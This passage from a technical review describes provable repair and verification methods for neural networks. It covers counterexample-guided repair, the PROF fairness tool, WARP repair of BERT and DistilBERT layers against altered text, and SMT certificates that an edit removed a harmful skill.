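| Neural network | Bounded | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded | No |
| Any model, with a verifier that may return any counterexample | Any | No |

For a linear model, the worst violation always lies at a corner of the input set. There are finitely many corners, and a corner cannot fail again once the repair loop has added it to the list of counterexamples, so the loop must end. In a neural network, the worst violation can lie anywhere and can move whenever the weights change. It is therefore still unknown whether the loop always ends in the most important case, a neural network with a bounded input set.

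The loop can fail even on a very small model. Let f(x) = θ − x, and require f(x) ≥ 0 for all x from 0 to 1 with θ as close to 0 as possible. Starting from θ = 0, the worst counterexample is x = 1, which gives the correct answer θ = 1 in one step. A verifier that stops at the first counterexample it finds could instead return x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10 and so on. Each counterexample raises θ a little, but θ never passes 1/2.

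Boetius and colleagues attempted 34 repairs of ACAS Xu networks and 50 of a digit classifier. Searching for the worst counterexample often reduced the number of repair rounds, but each search took so long that stopping at the first counterexample found was usually faster overall. On the digit classifier, they saved more time by trying a quick attack first and calling the verifier only when the attack failed.

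The loop is unnecessary for linear models, because a solver can impose the requirement at all the corners at once. Boetius and colleagues did this for 100 small models that predict where a database stores a record. Under the tighter of two error limits, 72% of the models met the requirement, compared with 58% and 30% for two tools that use the loop. Their method finds a repair whenever one exists, so the remaining 28% presumably cannot be repaired.

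### Repairing unfair decisions

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan et al., 2026) describes PROF, a tool that applies region repair to individual fairness. PROF starts with 100 people from the training data. For each person, the repaired network must give the same decision to everyone who differs from them only in protected attributes. Some tests also allow a slight difference in one other attribute.

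PROF first uses gradient descent to shrink, for each group of similar people, the range of values that the network can produce just before its last layer. It then changes the last layer by solving a mixed-integer linear program, in which a binary variable for each group determines whether all its members get a yes or all get a no.

The precision of the bounds determines how much the last layer has to change. In one example from the paper, the output is

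y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂),

where x₁ lies between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The output must not be negative. Interval bounds allow h₁ and h₂ to reach 14 at the same time, so both weights would have to move from −0.1 to −0.036. Linear bounds in x₁ and x₂ limit their sum to 19.6, which allows weights of −0.051. The true maximum of the sum is 16, so −0.0625 would be enough. PROF uses the linear bounds, and the dual of a linear program turns them into constraints that the solver can handle.

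Ma and colleagues tested nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. The table shows the average share of people for whom at least one similar person gets a different decision. GRFT is the best of three earlier repair methods.

| People tested | Before repair | GRFT | PROF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 in the repair set | 9.22% | 2.78% | 0% |
| The full datasets | 10.56% | 3.02% | 0.43% |
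| 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 1.31% | 0.33% |

Only the zero in the first row is a guarantee, and it covers the regions around 100 people. The paper's main figures, 95.93% and 93.16%, are the relative reductions in the other two rows. Ma and colleagues describe the second figure as a result for the entire input space, but it comes from a random sample. After the repair, four tools that search specifically for discrimination still found violations, on average 5% to 16% as many as before.

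The repairs took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.27 percentage points. Some loss is expected because the program requires a single decision for each group but does not require that decision to be correct. The comparison leaves out the simple alternative of deleting the protected attribute.

### Inner layers of a transformer

Provable repair of transformers had mostly changed the last layer, which has few weights if there are only two classes. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the layer before it, which has 768 × 768 weights. Because an activation function follows this layer, WARP uses a tangent to estimate how a weight change affects each margin. The estimate would be exact in a decoupled network but is only approximate here, so WARP solves for a small change, recomputes the tangents and repeats until every listed failure has a margin of at least 1 in the real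 network. The network keeps its ordinary structure, but a failure to find a repair does not prove that none exists.

The developer also lists inputs whose predictions must stay the same. Hsu and colleagues used 200 to 800 such inputs, along with 47 to 108 failures, which were sentences altered to fool the network. They tested two small language models, BERT and DistilBERT, on judging whether a review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. WARP corrected all the listed failures and preserved all the predictions that had to stay the same. The table shows accuracy on other inputs, with results for fine-tuning all layers in brackets.

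| Task and model | Ordinary text, before | Ordinary text, after | Altered text, before | Altered text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, DistilBERT | 98.2% | 91.4% (93.6%) | 22.3% | 69.0% (50.2%) |
| Reviews, BERT | 98.5% | 92.7% (93.8%) | 23.2% | 64.7% (56.7%) |
| Inference, DistilBERT | 99.2% | 83.8% (80.8%) | 37.4% | 44.1% (36.3%) |
| Inference, BERT | 99.0% | 86.2% (87.4%) | 39.3% | 47.9% (40.1%) |

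The repair clearly helped with altered reviews, but both models were still less than 50% accurate on altered inference problems. The repair also had large side effects. Hsu and colleagues chose ordinary texts that the models had classified correctly just before the repair, and the repaired models misclassified between 7% and 16% of them. When the repair was run without the list of predictions to preserve, accuracy on ordinary text fell almost to zero.

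The tests also made little use of the larger layer. To limit computation, each round could change the weights only within a restricted set of directions. The paper's formula gives 2 · 768 = 1,536 free parameters, as many as there are weights in the last layer, although the paper gives the figure as 3,072.

WARP also uses the margin and a Lipschitz bound to certify a small region around each repaired input. For reviews, the average radius was 0.222 for DistilBERT and 0.020 for BERT. These radii apply to the activations entering the repaired layer. Changing a word affects every transformer layer below and may move those activations much further, so the guarantee for actual text covers only the listed inputs.

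### Proving that an edit removed a skill

Developers also edit networks to remove a harmful skill, for example by deleting the neurons that seem responsible for it, and then test whether the skill is gone. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) replaces these tests with proofs that cover a region of inputs. Its method checks an existing edit rather than computing one.

In the basic setting, a network has one hidden layer of ReLUs and one output for each skill, where a positive output means the skill is present. Removal requires this output to be at most 0 for every input in a region. Preservation requires the output for another skill to keep the correct sign on its own regions, which is less strict than equivalence with the original network. An SMT solver checks both conditions with exact fractions. The solver can also be run on gradually larger regions to find how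 far each guarantee extends.

Uddin and colleagues prove that no finite set of tests can establish removal if the tester sees only outputs and chooses inputs by a fixed rule, even one that takes earlier answers into account. Suppose a tester tries x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the edited network computes

ReLU(x − 0.54) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.55) + ReLU(x − 0.56) − 0.005.

The output is positive between 0.545 and 0.555, but every test falls outside that interval and returns −0.005, so the skill appears to be gone. A finer grid would detect the interval, but a network with a narrow enough positive interval would pass that grid too. The theorem does not cover random testing, which can show that such intervals are probably rare but cannot rule them out.

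In one constructed network, the solver found a surviving skill that tests on a grid of 40,401 inputs and on 300 random inputs had missed. Such gaps can also arise in ordinary training. A search of 80 trained networks for each number of inputs from two to five found no gaps in those with two or three inputs, and three gaps in those with four or five. The surviving regions filled less than 1.5 millionths of the domain.

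Uddin and colleagues also report certificates for a small standard transformer, using sound bounds because the exact solver cannot represent its softmax. These certificates cover continuous regions of the network's internal numerical representation of the text. All the proofs need a precise definition of when the skill is present, which Uddin and colleagues acknowledge may not exist for real harmful capabilities.
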